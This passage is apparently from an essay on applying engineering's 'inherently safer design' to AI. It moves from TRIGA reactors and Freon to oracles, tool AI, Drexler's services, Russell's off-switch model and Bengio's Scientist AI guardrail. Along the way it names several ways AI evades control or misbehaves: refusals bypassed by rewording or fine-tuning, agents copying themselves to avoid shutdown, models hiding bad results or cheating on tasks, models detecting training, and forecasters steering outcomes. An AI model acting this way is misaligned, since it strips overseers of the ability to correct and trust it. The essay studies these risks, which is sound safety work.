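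Even the TRIGA has this problem at higher power. According to the IAEA, a TRIGA can survive the loss of its water up to about 1.5 MW, but beyond that it needs an emergency cooling system. The largest ones also have pumps, with monitors that shut the reactor down if the flow is too low. These are active safeguards of the kind Teller's group wanted to avoid relying on. Producing commercial quantities of molybdenum-99, an isotope used in medical scans, typically takes 5 MW or more, so a customer who wants to make it has to accept a reactor that relies partly on an added system for protection against decay heat.

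General Atomic made some of its fuel with uranium enriched to between 70 and 93% so that the fuel would give more power and last longer. A thief or a government could use such material in a bomb, a hazard that Teller's requirement about children in the control room did not cover. By the late 1970s this worry had led the company to develop fuel with lower enrichment, and all the TRIGAs now in operation use uranium enriched to less than 20%.

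### Freon and the hazards nobody had listed

The first TRIGA's cooling coils used Freon, the trade name for a family of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Freon also began as an inherently safer design. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable; sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive; or light hydrocarbons, which are flammable. Around 1930 a group led by the American engineer Thomas Midgley looked for a replacement that was neither toxic nor flammable. Midgley demonstrated the result to an audience of chemists by inhaling it and using it to blow out a candle.

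Freon was an excellent substitute when judged by the hazards people worried about at the time. Its safety did not depend on valves or alarms, and no user could switch it off. Midgley's group could not have found the flaw by testing refrigerators more carefully, because the harm occurred in the ozone layer, many kilometres up.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs such as Freon after they escape into the air. The stability that made Freon safe in a kitchen also means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down, so it drifts up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off its chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet light.

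In 1985, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which they phased out CFCs. Manufacturers turned to hydrofluorocarbons, which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. Some manufacturers have returned to flammable refrigerants, but in smaller quantities. Hendershot mentions home refrigerators that use as little as 120 grams of isobutane, which limits how much can burn.

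Hendershot concludes that engineers can call a design inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. A change can also move a hazard to someone else instead of removing it. A water treatment works that replaces chlorine gas with bleach protects its neighbours, but Santo and colleagues point out that the bleach factory may then need more chlorine. Any claim of inherent safety therefore depends on a list of known hazards and on someone having considered the whole system.

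### Three tests for an AI design

We can turn these cases into three tests for a developer who calls an AI system safe by design.

- Does the safety survive if someone removes the added safeguards? The TRIGA stays safe with its control rods out.
- Does it survive greater capability? The TRIGA needs extra cooling at higher power, and a few thousand tonnes of Freon would have done far less damage than the millions that people eventually released.
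- Which hazards does it not cover? For the TRIGA these include decay heat and theft, and for Freon, the loss of ozone.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests does badly when someone removes the safeguards, because the refusals are themselves a safeguard and the harmful knowledge remains in the model. Anyone who holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, and a cleverly worded request sometimes gets past the refusals without further training. The closest match in Hendershot's ranking is probably procedural protection, like teaching an operator to close a valve, except that here the model is both the operator and the hazard. A more capable model may recognise more disguised requests, but it also reveals more when it misses one. Refusals also do not prevent harm that nobody asked for, including harm from a model's own misaligned aims.

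Leaving dangerous data out of pretraining is closer to what Kletz had in mind. If a developer removed every paper on making viruses more infectious, stripping away the model's refusals would reveal much less, because the model would never have learned the details. Someone could still supply the papers by training the model on them or pasting them into a question. A more capable model might also work out the missing steps from ordinary biology, or find the papers itself if it had a web browser. Researchers are testing how well filtering withstands such workarounds. Even perfect filtering would cover only the subjects the developer thought to remove, so a model that knew nothing about viruses could still commit fraud if it had access to a bank account.

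The third case is the hospital group's predictor, which cannot act on the outside world by itself. But a programmer could write a loop that queries the predictor for the action most likely to produce a certain result, carries out that action, feeds back the outcome and repeats. The resulting program is an agent, although nobody has changed the predictor or removed a safeguard from it. So the safety should survive anything that users can easily add, as well as the removal of safeguards.

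This arrangement also gets more dangerous as the predictor improves, because a better predictor makes a better agent. If the predictor has no aims of its own, the arrangement has one advantage over an ordinary agent, which is that an inspector can read the goal the programmer wrote down. But the most probable route to a harmless goal may be harmful, and the programmer may have a harmful goal. Some misuse does not even need the loop. For example, a poisoner could use the same predictor that chemists use to identify molecules that would poison patients.

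An off switch is purely an added safeguard, so removing it removes all of its protection. Developers could improve on a plain button by making an agent stop unless a person renews its permission every hour, much as a lawn mower stops when its operator releases the handle. If the operator stopped paying attention, the agent would then stop rather than keep running unsupervised. This is still active protection, though, and it works only if the agent really stops. An agent might avoid being stopped by copying its own code onto another computer, as a model did in Bengio's example. A more capable agent would have more ways to avoid being stopped, and would get more done before anyone noticed a problem. The switch can't undo harm that has already happened, and an operator would have no reason to use it if the harm looked like good work. Switching off an agent may also be hard once a hospital depends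 on it. These limits are not a reason to leave out the switch. Operators of TRIGA reactors use control rods every day, even though the fuel itself limits power surges.

### Where the comparison with engineering breaks down

Chemical engineers reviewing a plant have drawings of every vessel, pipe and valve, and they know what each should contain. They can use these to ask what would happen if a pipe became blocked or a tank overheated. Kletz's advice is useful because engineers can check what a plant contains.

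The principle that "what you don't have can't leak" also applies to AI models, but it is much harder to find out what a model doesn't have. A developer can delete a document from the training data but cannot inspect the weights to confirm that the corresponding ability is missing. Tests can show that an ability is present, but if they don't find it, the ability may be absent or the testers may have asked the wrong questions.

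Even with complete drawings, engineers miss hazards. Hendershot describes a plant where workers had followed the standard procedure for more than twenty years, leaving a heated pipe full of waste after each transfer. One weekend the pipe burst, but the building was empty and nobody was hurt. Investigators found that the waste could decompose violently if it contained enough water and got hot enough, a reaction nobody had known about. They then used laboratory experiments to find where else in the plant this could happen, and removed the sources of water wherever they could.

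Their discovery was useful throughout the plant because the same mixture reacts in the same way in any vessel. AI developers have nothing as dependable. If testers find that a model cheats on one kind of task, they can guess that it will cheat on similar ones, but they have no equivalent of chemistry for working out which tasks are similar. The TRIGA's designers were in an even better position, because they could calculate how strongly heat would weaken the reaction before they built a test assembly. The measurements agreed satisfactorily with the prediction, according to the IAEA. Nobody can yet calculate what aims a model will acquire in training.

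Another difference is that many people try to talk models out of their refusals, while the behaviour of a hydrogen atom can't be changed by persuasion. Minimising also works less well for software. A plant that keeps half as much chlorine can leak only half as much, but a model is a file, so someone who needs more capability than a small model has can run a thousand copies of it.

The comparison works best for the things around the model, which engineers assemble and can list, such as its tools, accounts and network connections. Here too, some hazards have to stay because they are what the customer is paying for. A refinery's petrol has to burn, and an agent that books flights has to be able to spend money. But the agent doesn't need an account with no spending limit, and it probably doesn't need to write and run its own software.

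## Which AI systems would be enough, and how safe they could be

Everyone knew what a chemical plant was for, so Kletz could ask whether it needed so much cyclohexane. It is harder to say how much an AI system needs to be able to do, because people who favour limited systems want them for different reasons. Some want most of AI's benefits, such as new medicines, without the worst risks. Others want protection against dangerous AI built by others, or help with research on making later AI safe. A system could be enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

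### What each purpose requires

An AI system can be useful even if it provides fewer benefits than a general agent would. If limited systems gave the hospital group three quarters of the useful drugs that a general agent would find, patients would still be much better off than they are now. The abilities a system needs also depend on the job. Reading scans requires great accuracy on one kind of image, and translating a contract requires wide knowledge, but neither requires the ability to send messages or spend money.

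When AI is used for protection, the minimum capability it needs depends on the attacker. A defence that takes a day to respond is no use against an agent that can break into a hospital's network in an hour, and the minimum rises whenever attackers improve. Small gaps also matter more here. If a defence stops 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is about 63%.

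A system for safety research would need to be roughly as capable as a good human researcher in one field. It could work in a closed laboratory, and people could read its results before anyone used them. However, it would help only if it arrived before the systems that people wanted to make safe. Its mistakes may also be hard to notice. Clinical trials expose useless drugs, but a safety method that doesn't work could look fine until someone relied on it for a much more capable system.

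### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted possible AI systems by how they act. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues broad and perhaps very long-range aims without waiting for commands. A tool is software not designed to pursue goals, like a far more capable spreadsheet.

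An oracle that only answers questions is easier to confine than a system that acts directly, because it needs only a narrow channel for questions and answers. Bostrom suggested resetting the oracle after every question so that it would gain nothing by steering its users toward easier ones. Its owners could also put each question to several oracles with different code and read the answer only if they all agreed, since oracles that could not communicate would have trouble agreeing on the same lie. People can easily check some answers, such as mathematical proofs, and can check a random sample of the rest, though sampling would not catch an oracle that told the truth only when it expected a check.

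*Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises the argument that each type could more or less do the work of the others. For example, someone could ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follow them. The types therefore differ more in which precautions people can take than in what they could eventually achieve. Bostrom also did not think that the most confined type was clearly the safest. An oracle that works perfectly gives enormous power to whoever asks the questions, while a sovereign could in principle resist a corrupt owner.

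Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI would naturally take the form of tools. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) quotes his example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky thought a tool and an agent could share a first step, calculating the action that would best serve some purpose. The tool then displays the result, while the agent carries it out.

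Bostrom worried about the calculation, because a powerful search can find a solution that meets the stated requirement in a way nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers set an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator without a capacitor, a part engineers would normally consider necessary. The algorithm turned the circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up a signal from nearby computers. A person who follows a plan of this kind without understanding it could do as much harm as an AI agent. According to the blog post *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan may even be to let the AI act, since it is one of the most effective resources its owner has. People could refuse that recommendation, but they have no such chance once an agent has acted.

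### Services, limited tasks and research assistants

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs a single general system. His "comprehensive AI services" would be a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, including developing new services. Together they could do nearly everything.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of psychology, chemistry and history, but its task is to turn one text into another. If developers optimise it for quality and low compute use, training penalises any computation that does not improve the translation. They would also keep development separate from use, so the finished system would not change and they could test it thoroughly before release.

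The difficulty is coordinating the services. Somebody has to divide a large job among them, and a coordinating service that plans over months, remembers what happened and directs the others looks a lot like an agent. Drexler accepts that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study, and that his services could help people build dangerous agents. Frontier companies have also partly departed from his approach by selling one general model for translation, programming and chemistry. They still run it as many separate sessions, some of which are bounded much as Drexler described.

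In notes from the mid-2010s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, described a single powerful but task-directed system, which Bostrom would call a genie. It would do only limited jobs chosen by its users, with few side effects. He also proposed building the least that would be enough, so the first such system should protect the world by whatever route requires the least dangerous kind of thinking. For instance, if a job requires only knowledge of materials, the system should not build detailed models of human minds, which it could use to manipulate people.

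However, giving an AI system a limited task does not guarantee that it will limit its effort. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep counting and building equipment to help it count. If it were 99.9% sure, a check that made it 99.99% sure would still raise its chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, and the goal includes no penalty for harming others in the process. The designers would have to specify acceptable side effects and a stopping point, and nobody knows how to do this reliably for a very capable agent.

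For safety research, the least capable system that would be enough is an AI research assistant. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. People would build a system just capable and trustworthy enough to help solve the rest of the alignment problem, instead of solving it for every future system themselves. In 2023 OpenAI formed a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to do this. The podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) describes the team's aim as a trustworthy AI researcher at about human level, with four years to solve the problem. Both men left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team.

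Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. If so, people could use ideas they could not have produced themselves. But the evaluation has to be very good when most ideas are bad. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work, and reviewers accept all 10 but also 5% of the others. They would accept about 60 proposals, of which only one in six would work. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations in its trial useful, which suggests that people can recognise at least some bad safety research, and that the assistant Leike wanted did not yet exist in November 2026.

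### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because a person who tries to switch it off probably has information it lacks.

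Russell and his colleagues worked this out in a simple model. Let *U* be the value to a person of some action the machine is considering. The machine can act at once, switch itself off or ask. If the person knows *U* and allows the action only when *U* is positive, the expected values are

act = E[*U*]

switch off = 0

ask = E[max(*U*, 0)]

and asking is never worse than either alternative. For example, if an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that an experiment is worth 10 to the hospital and a 30% chance that it is worth −10, acting has an expected value of 4 and asking has an expected value of 7.

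The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, asking is worth 5, which is still better than acting. But once the agent is more than 80% sure that the experiment is worthwhile, it trusts its own judgment more than the person's and does better, by its own estimate, to go ahead without asking. That is fine if it has learned the person's preferences correctly, but an agent that has confidently learned the wrong ones would stop asking when it most needs correction. So Russell's approach protects people most while the agent is still learning, and designers would need some other way to confirm that it had learned well.

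### Keeping three properties apart

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is less concerned about high autonomy, generality or intelligence alone than about AI systems that combine them. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre would permit a bidding program that acts by itself, a small language model with general knowledge, or a system like AlphaGo, which excels at one board game. He thinks a system with two of the three properties would need careful management. He says developers should not build one with all three, at least until someone can guarantee its safety, and he wants legal limits on computing power to help enforce this restriction.

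Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. Chemists and doctors already exist, so he would give them powerful tools instead of replacing them. He admits that cures would take longer and that this is a real loss. He accepts the delay because people who wait can still have the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This argument is weaker for patients who will die in the meantime, and they may reasonably want to know how long the wait will be.

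Aguirre does not claim that tools are automatically safe, but he compares the difference between a tool and an autonomous system to the difference between a chainsaw and a pet tiger. For any system with some autonomy, he wants a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply some of these reasons. Until then, his scheme depends on people deciding when a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence counts as high. These decisions are urgent because the agents of late 2026 are general, increasingly capable, and able to work unaided for hours on some tasks.

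The table compares the proposals. It omits the sovereign, which leaves nothing out.

| Proposal | Purpose | Property removed | Still to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (Bostrom) | Answers for science and safety research | Direct action | Manipulative answers, misuse by the operator |
| Genie (Bostrom) | Benefits, one command at a time | Open-ended mandate | Conveying what a command means, stopping a command that goes wrong |
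| Tool (Karnofsky) | Benefits | Goals | Harmful plans that a powerful search might find |
| Comprehensive services (Drexler) | Benefits and defence | A single system with broad, lasting aims | Coordination without an agent, misuse |
| Task-directed system (Yudkowsky) | Protection | Open-ended goals, unnecessary kinds of thinking | Limits on side effects, a task that is safe and sufficient |
| Minimal research system (Leike) | Safety research | Ability beyond what the research needs | Trust in the assistant, reliable review of its work |
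| Machine uncertain about preferences (Russell) | Benefits | Certainty about the goal | Learning preferences correctly, deference once confident |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | Benefits | The combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Measuring the three properties, enforcing the limit |

### One drug, designed three ways

Suppose the hospital group wants a drug that blocks an enzyme a parasite needs. Chemists would ask an oracle for a molecule that blocks this enzyme without affecting human enzymes. The oracle would return a structure, the reasons for choosing it and instructions for making it. The chemists would make the molecule, test it and ask another question. They could find out within days whether it blocked the enzyme, but a rare effect on the heart might take years to appear, so a bad answer could harm patients even though the oracle itself cannot act.

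With Drexler's services, one system would predict the enzyme's shape and another would propose molecules that fit it. Others would estimate toxicity, plan the manufacture and help design the trial. Drexler argues that automating medical research does not require anyone to define human welfare. The toxicity service, for example, can predict liver damage without such a definition. If its predictions are poor, the chemists can test and replace that one service. They might still miss an error that arises between services, such as when a manufacturing step introduces an impurity that the toxicity service never assessed.

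A general agent given the goal of producing a treatment would read the literature, order chemicals, run experiments in an automated laboratory and revise its plan after seeing the results. It could learn from failures much faster than a research group that meets weekly. It would also have money, suppliers and control of equipment, and it might hide a disappointing result if its training had rewarded apparent success. Russell's version of the agent would stop to ask before taking an expensive or doubtful step. Aguirre would probably accept the oracle and the services, but not an agent with expert ability in many fields.

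How much time the agent saves depends on how long the rest of the project takes. In an invented example, a project needs one year of design, two years of laboratory work and seven years of clinical trials and approval. An oracle that cut the design to a month would shorten the project from 10 years to about 9.1. If the services also halved the laboratory work, the total would be about 8.1 years. An agent that cut the laboratory work to three months instead would bring the total to about 7.3 years. It would do the laboratory work four times as fast as the services but shorten the whole project by only about 9%. Trials take years because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients, and making the AI more autonomous doesn't remove that wait.

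### Whether tools stay tools

Other work has fewer unavoidable delays. In Branwen's example of high-speed trading, a human check that took up half the time of each decision would halve the program's potential speed. He argues that customers mostly want results and accept advice only as a substitute. A driver, for example, would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. As programs improve, the human in the loop may also become the weaker part. In "advanced chess", people played with computer assistance, and for years their choices improved the play. By Branwen's account, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007.

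Branwen's more original argument is that agents will be better even at answering questions, because a system that chooses what to look at learns more. Suppose a chemist wants to find the dose at which a drug starts to work, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Trying doses at random takes something like 1,000 experiments. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes only ten, because each experiment halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. His example from AI is AlphaGo, which became about as good as a professional by learning to predict human moves, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

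He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting does not help. It also considers only performance, and a buyer may care about other things. For example, a hospital that is liable for what its software orders could sensibly prefer a system that cannot place orders.

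The argument about learning has a different weakness, because most of the choices Branwen describes happen inside the computer. He counts a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on as an action, and by that standard every transformer is already something of an agent. Choosing the next dose to test doesn't require control of the laboratory either. A tool can recommend each dose for a chemist to test, and they would still need only ten experiments instead of 1,000. A system that only makes recommendations can therefore get much of the advantage, though some of it requires direct contact with the world.

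AI products since then have mostly gone the way Branwen expected. In 2023 a program called Auto-GPT ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal by itself, though it often got stuck. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for customers, and a month later Anthropic previewed Claude Code, which edits and runs software. By late 2026, agents were doing some of OpenAI's research without help. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

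Some evidence also supports the argument about intelligence. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 model answered about 20% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, without tools and about 25% when it could browse the web and run code. Being able to act improved the score, although part of the gain could come from finding answers online, and browsing is far less dangerous than spending money. Human oversight has also become lighter in places. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs most commands, but Anthropic lets users turn these requests off because many don't want to be interrupted so often.

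This history does not show that tools become agents on their own. Auto-GPT was a loop around a model that OpenAI had not trained for long independent work, and it was not much use. The agents of 2025 worked better after companies had spent heavily on reinforcement learning for tasks with many steps. Companies could have spent that money on better predictions instead, but they made the choice that Branwen said the market would push them toward. Now that capable agents exist, it costs much less to turn a question-answering product into one.

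The market hasn't turned all software into agents either. People still use spreadsheets, and a program that predicts the shape of a protein is useful without being able to act on its own. Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions, where speed often matters, from strategic ones, where quality matters more. If a system can make an excellent strategic decision, it can also suggest several excellent options, and senior people will probably want to make the choice themselves. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about the thousands of smaller decisions made below them, which may together determine what an organisation does. The guide *Superintelligence 15* notes that checking an AI system once a day is a small burden, but approving every step could make the system uncompetitive, especially when the oversight exists mainly to prevent rare disasters.

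A limited system is most likely to succeed where people or physical processes already limit how fast work gets done, where buyers suffer the consequences of mistakes, or where the system would be almost as useful if it only recommended actions. Drug design meets these conditions fairly well, but software engineering does not.

### Protection against systems without limits

Even if every hospital preferred a predictor, somebody else could build an unlimited agent. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no limited system could prevent this. To stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, a system would have to do something very powerful, and he thought any system able to do that would already be dangerous. He challenged people to name an act weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work, and said nobody had.

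Drexler disagrees because he expects services with superhuman ability to exist before superhuman agents do. In his account, people could use these services to prepare while nobody is opposing them, for instance by finding and repairing weaknesses in software and getting better at detecting attacks. Defences would then be in place before a dangerous agent appeared. They would only have to withstand the agent, even if it were more intelligent than all of them combined.

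Fast protection does not always need a general agent. If an attack starts on one computer and doubles its reach every ten minutes, it will have reached 4,096 computers after two hours. A person might need that long to approve a response, but a simple program with permission to disconnect any infected computer could respond within a minute. Aguirre's rule would allow this program because, although autonomous, it is neither general nor very intelligent. However, the program works only against attacks that its designers anticipated and that it can detect, and an unlimited agent might persuade an employee to reconnect the computer.

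Drexler's case depends on defenders having a head start, but general agents already exist, although their abilities are far from unlimited. Preparation can also be slow even with a good defensive system, because a limited AI can find a flaw in a hospital's software in minutes but the hospital may take six months to install the repair. Yudkowsky's case assumes that protection has to come from one decisive act. Many modest security improvements might provide some of the same protection, but nobody can test in advance whether they would hold against an agent much more capable than any that now exists. Aguirre doesn't want to rely on them holding, so he wants governments to stop anyone from building such an agent while people use limited systems to strengthen defences.

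## Two designs meant to be safe by construction

Most of the proposals for limited systems specify what an AI system should lack, but not how to build it that way. Two research efforts address how to build one. Scientist AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, is a plan for training a predictor that never acquires aims of its own. Guaranteed safe AI would let a system act, but only where a mathematical proof shows that its actions stay within set limits. Bengio co-wrote the founding papers of both.

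### Relabelling what people say

Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. That June, he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* in the summer of 2026. They think present training gives models unintended aims in two ways. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate people, who want to survive and get their way. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effect on whoever rates them. Scientist AI changes the training data to address the first problem and the training objective to address the second.

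The change to the training data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Software would turn every document into two kinds of records. A factual record holds a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what, with the source and date. The paper's example is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. An ordinary language model learns to produce such sentences where they fit, whereas Scientist AI would learn only that the society made the claim, and would then have to explain why it did.

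Most text consists of people saying things, so a predictor could become very good at guessing what people say without learning to judge whether they are right. The designers therefore require that whenever a record has the form "A wrote X", the possible explanations include "X is true". They expect true statements to be favored as explanations because one fact can account for many records. For example, if a compound damages the liver, that fact explains laboratory notes, warning labels and lawsuits. They present this expectation as an assumption that experiments should test.

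Present language models do confuse what someone believes with what is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 statements, half of them false. A user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", so the right answer is always yes. Yet the models' accuracy depended on whether X was true, and the effect varied with the verb used. With some verbs, accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true statements, and with others it was 14 points lower. This supports Bengio's case for explicit labels, but a language model would probably have to do the labelling and could make the same mistake. The formal paper sets requirements for that step without supplying an algorithm.

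### Learning the posterior

The predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability of a statement after adjusting an initial estimate, called the prior, according to how well each possibility predicted the evidence.

Suppose the hospital group asks whether a compound kills a parasite, and the prior is 10%. The seller claims that it does. Sellers would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so

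posterior = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

The claim is weak evidence, because the seller would probably have made it even if the compound didn't work. Suppose a laboratory test then comes out positive, which happens 80% of the time if the compound works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The same calculation raises the probability that the compound works from 14% to about 73%. A system that treated the seller's claim as fact would have been certain before the test.

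Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for every statement in a language, so a neural network estimates it. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. The predictor gives each one a probability, and the system averages the results over several sets of steps. A user can read the steps, as with a chain of thought, but here the training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a step that sounds plausible but does not support the conclusion should increase the predictor's penalty.

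### Training without regard to consequences

A forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose the hospital group asks whether a drug will run short next month. If the system publishes a forecast of 10%, pharmacies stay calm and the chance of a shortage is 10%. If it publishes 99%, pharmacies stockpile and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but a system rewarded in training for its track record would do better with the second, because the more likely outcome would then happen 99% of the time instead of 90%. The system would therefore learn to cause shortages, even though nobody wanted them.

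Scientist AI's training excludes this kind of reward. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and nothing in training may reward, rank or select it for the effects of its answers. Developers may not choose between saved versions based on how they performed in use. They can add a forecast's outcome to the data for a later training run, but only as one more record for the predictor to explain.

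The predictor learns to predict what would follow from each answer it might give, so it could report that a forecast of 10% and a forecast of 99% would each come true if given. Ordinary code outside the predictor then picks one by a written rule, such as choosing the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Somebody still has to decide which future to bring about, but an inspector can read the rule.

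Bengio and colleagues call the formal version of this idea consequence invariance and illustrate it with a point that moves left or right along a line. The published forecast sets the odds, so any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor that preferred +5 could steer the point there by forecasting "right" whenever the point was to the left of +5 and "left" whenever it was to the right. A fully consequence-invariant predictor could not do this, because it has to treat mirror-image futures alike, but it could still steer the point toward zero, which is its own mirror image. They require consequence invariance only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors, and they concede that the property is difficult to test from behaviour.

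A company that sells the predictor may find it hard to keep the ban on selecting by results. It will notice which version its customers renew, and its engineers will want to make the next version more like that one, which would also be selecting by results, though more slowly.

### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer, the surrounding code asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the answer is withheld. It compares the two on a scale of log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If answering gives a 2% chance of harm and abstaining gives 1%, then

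log-odds if released = ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.89

log-odds if withheld = ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.60

and the difference is about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail withholds the answer. If answering gave a 1.5% chance of harm, the difference would be 0.41 and the answer would go out.

This scale limits increases in rare harms more tightly than increases in likely ones. Doubling a small risk adds about 0.7, so the same threshold blocks a rise from one in a million to two in a million and permits a rise from 50% to 61%. Extreme probabilities are capped, so increases among the very smallest risks may not count. A designer would probably want a second limit on the absolute increase in risk.

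Small permitted increases also add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.41 would all pass, and together they would take the chance of harm from 1% to about 38%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this but leave designers to show that a whole deployment stays within limits, perhaps by giving it a fixed risk budget. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be wrong when a doctor asks for help treating an overdose.

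### The safety bound and its assumptions

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that played down the right risks could let anything through. The main theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor. It counts a predictor as dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount over the whole deployment. The theorem states that

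chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All the predictors that random starting weights could produce can be grouped by their distance from the ideal posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

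The proof takes only a few lines, and the hard part is showing that the two quantities are small. The argument about *R* is that serious harm takes many errors that fit together. In one hypothetical example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 important turns in the conversation for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The argument about *C* is that training contains no signal about consequences, so nothing in it would favor the few dangerous predictors.

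Bengio and colleagues say that the huge exponent is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independent errors. Still, much depends on how far from independent the errors are. A predictor that had learned to underrate slow psychological damage would make the same mistake with every user. If one predictor in a hundred had this fault, and it was enough to cause the harm, *R* would be at least 1%. They reply that training must include plenty of questions about harm, and that a systematic error would be inconsistent with paraphrases and related facts, which would raise the training error. That should make such faults rarer, but they acknowledge that neither *R* nor *C* can be computed directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but finding none would not prove the claim.

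An appendix gives a fallback argument that doesn't rely on the claim about *C*. As computing power grows, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so if the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, the predictor would be too in the limit. This argument needs fewer assumptions, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous version of the predictor before that limit.

The bound covers only hidden aims in the predictor. It does not cover people misusing honest answers, honest mistakes from lack of data or computing power, agents built on top of the predictor, questions written to fool it, or interactions among several predictors. It also judges safety by the posterior rather than by what is true of the world, so it does not cover hazards that the evidence fails to reveal. For example, a perfectly honest predictor in 1930 would probably have told Midgley's group that Freon was safe.

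LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) fairly describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is too strong. Accuracy may well discourage hidden aims, but accurate answers can also help someone who wants to poison people.

### What LawZero has built and tested

The formal paper reports no results from a trained predictor. In April 2026 Bengio described two kinds of experiment to Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In one, LawZero trains small models from scratch with the new objective and compares them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it adjusts existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, to behave more like Scientist AI. The second approach is faster and would show whether models can become more honest without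 losing ability. But it gives up the mathematical guarantees, because the starting model has already learned to imitate people.

In one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either by switching parts off or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion adjustable weights, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch parts off during training and add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to work out whether it is in training. That is a reason to worry about testing present models, but it is little evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

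LawZero now has more resources to find out. In July 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale, according to LawZero (2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to a LawZero press release. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. The first use would be as a guardrail that monitors agents such as Anthropic's Claude and blocks actions it rates as too risky.

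### Objections, and Bengio's replies

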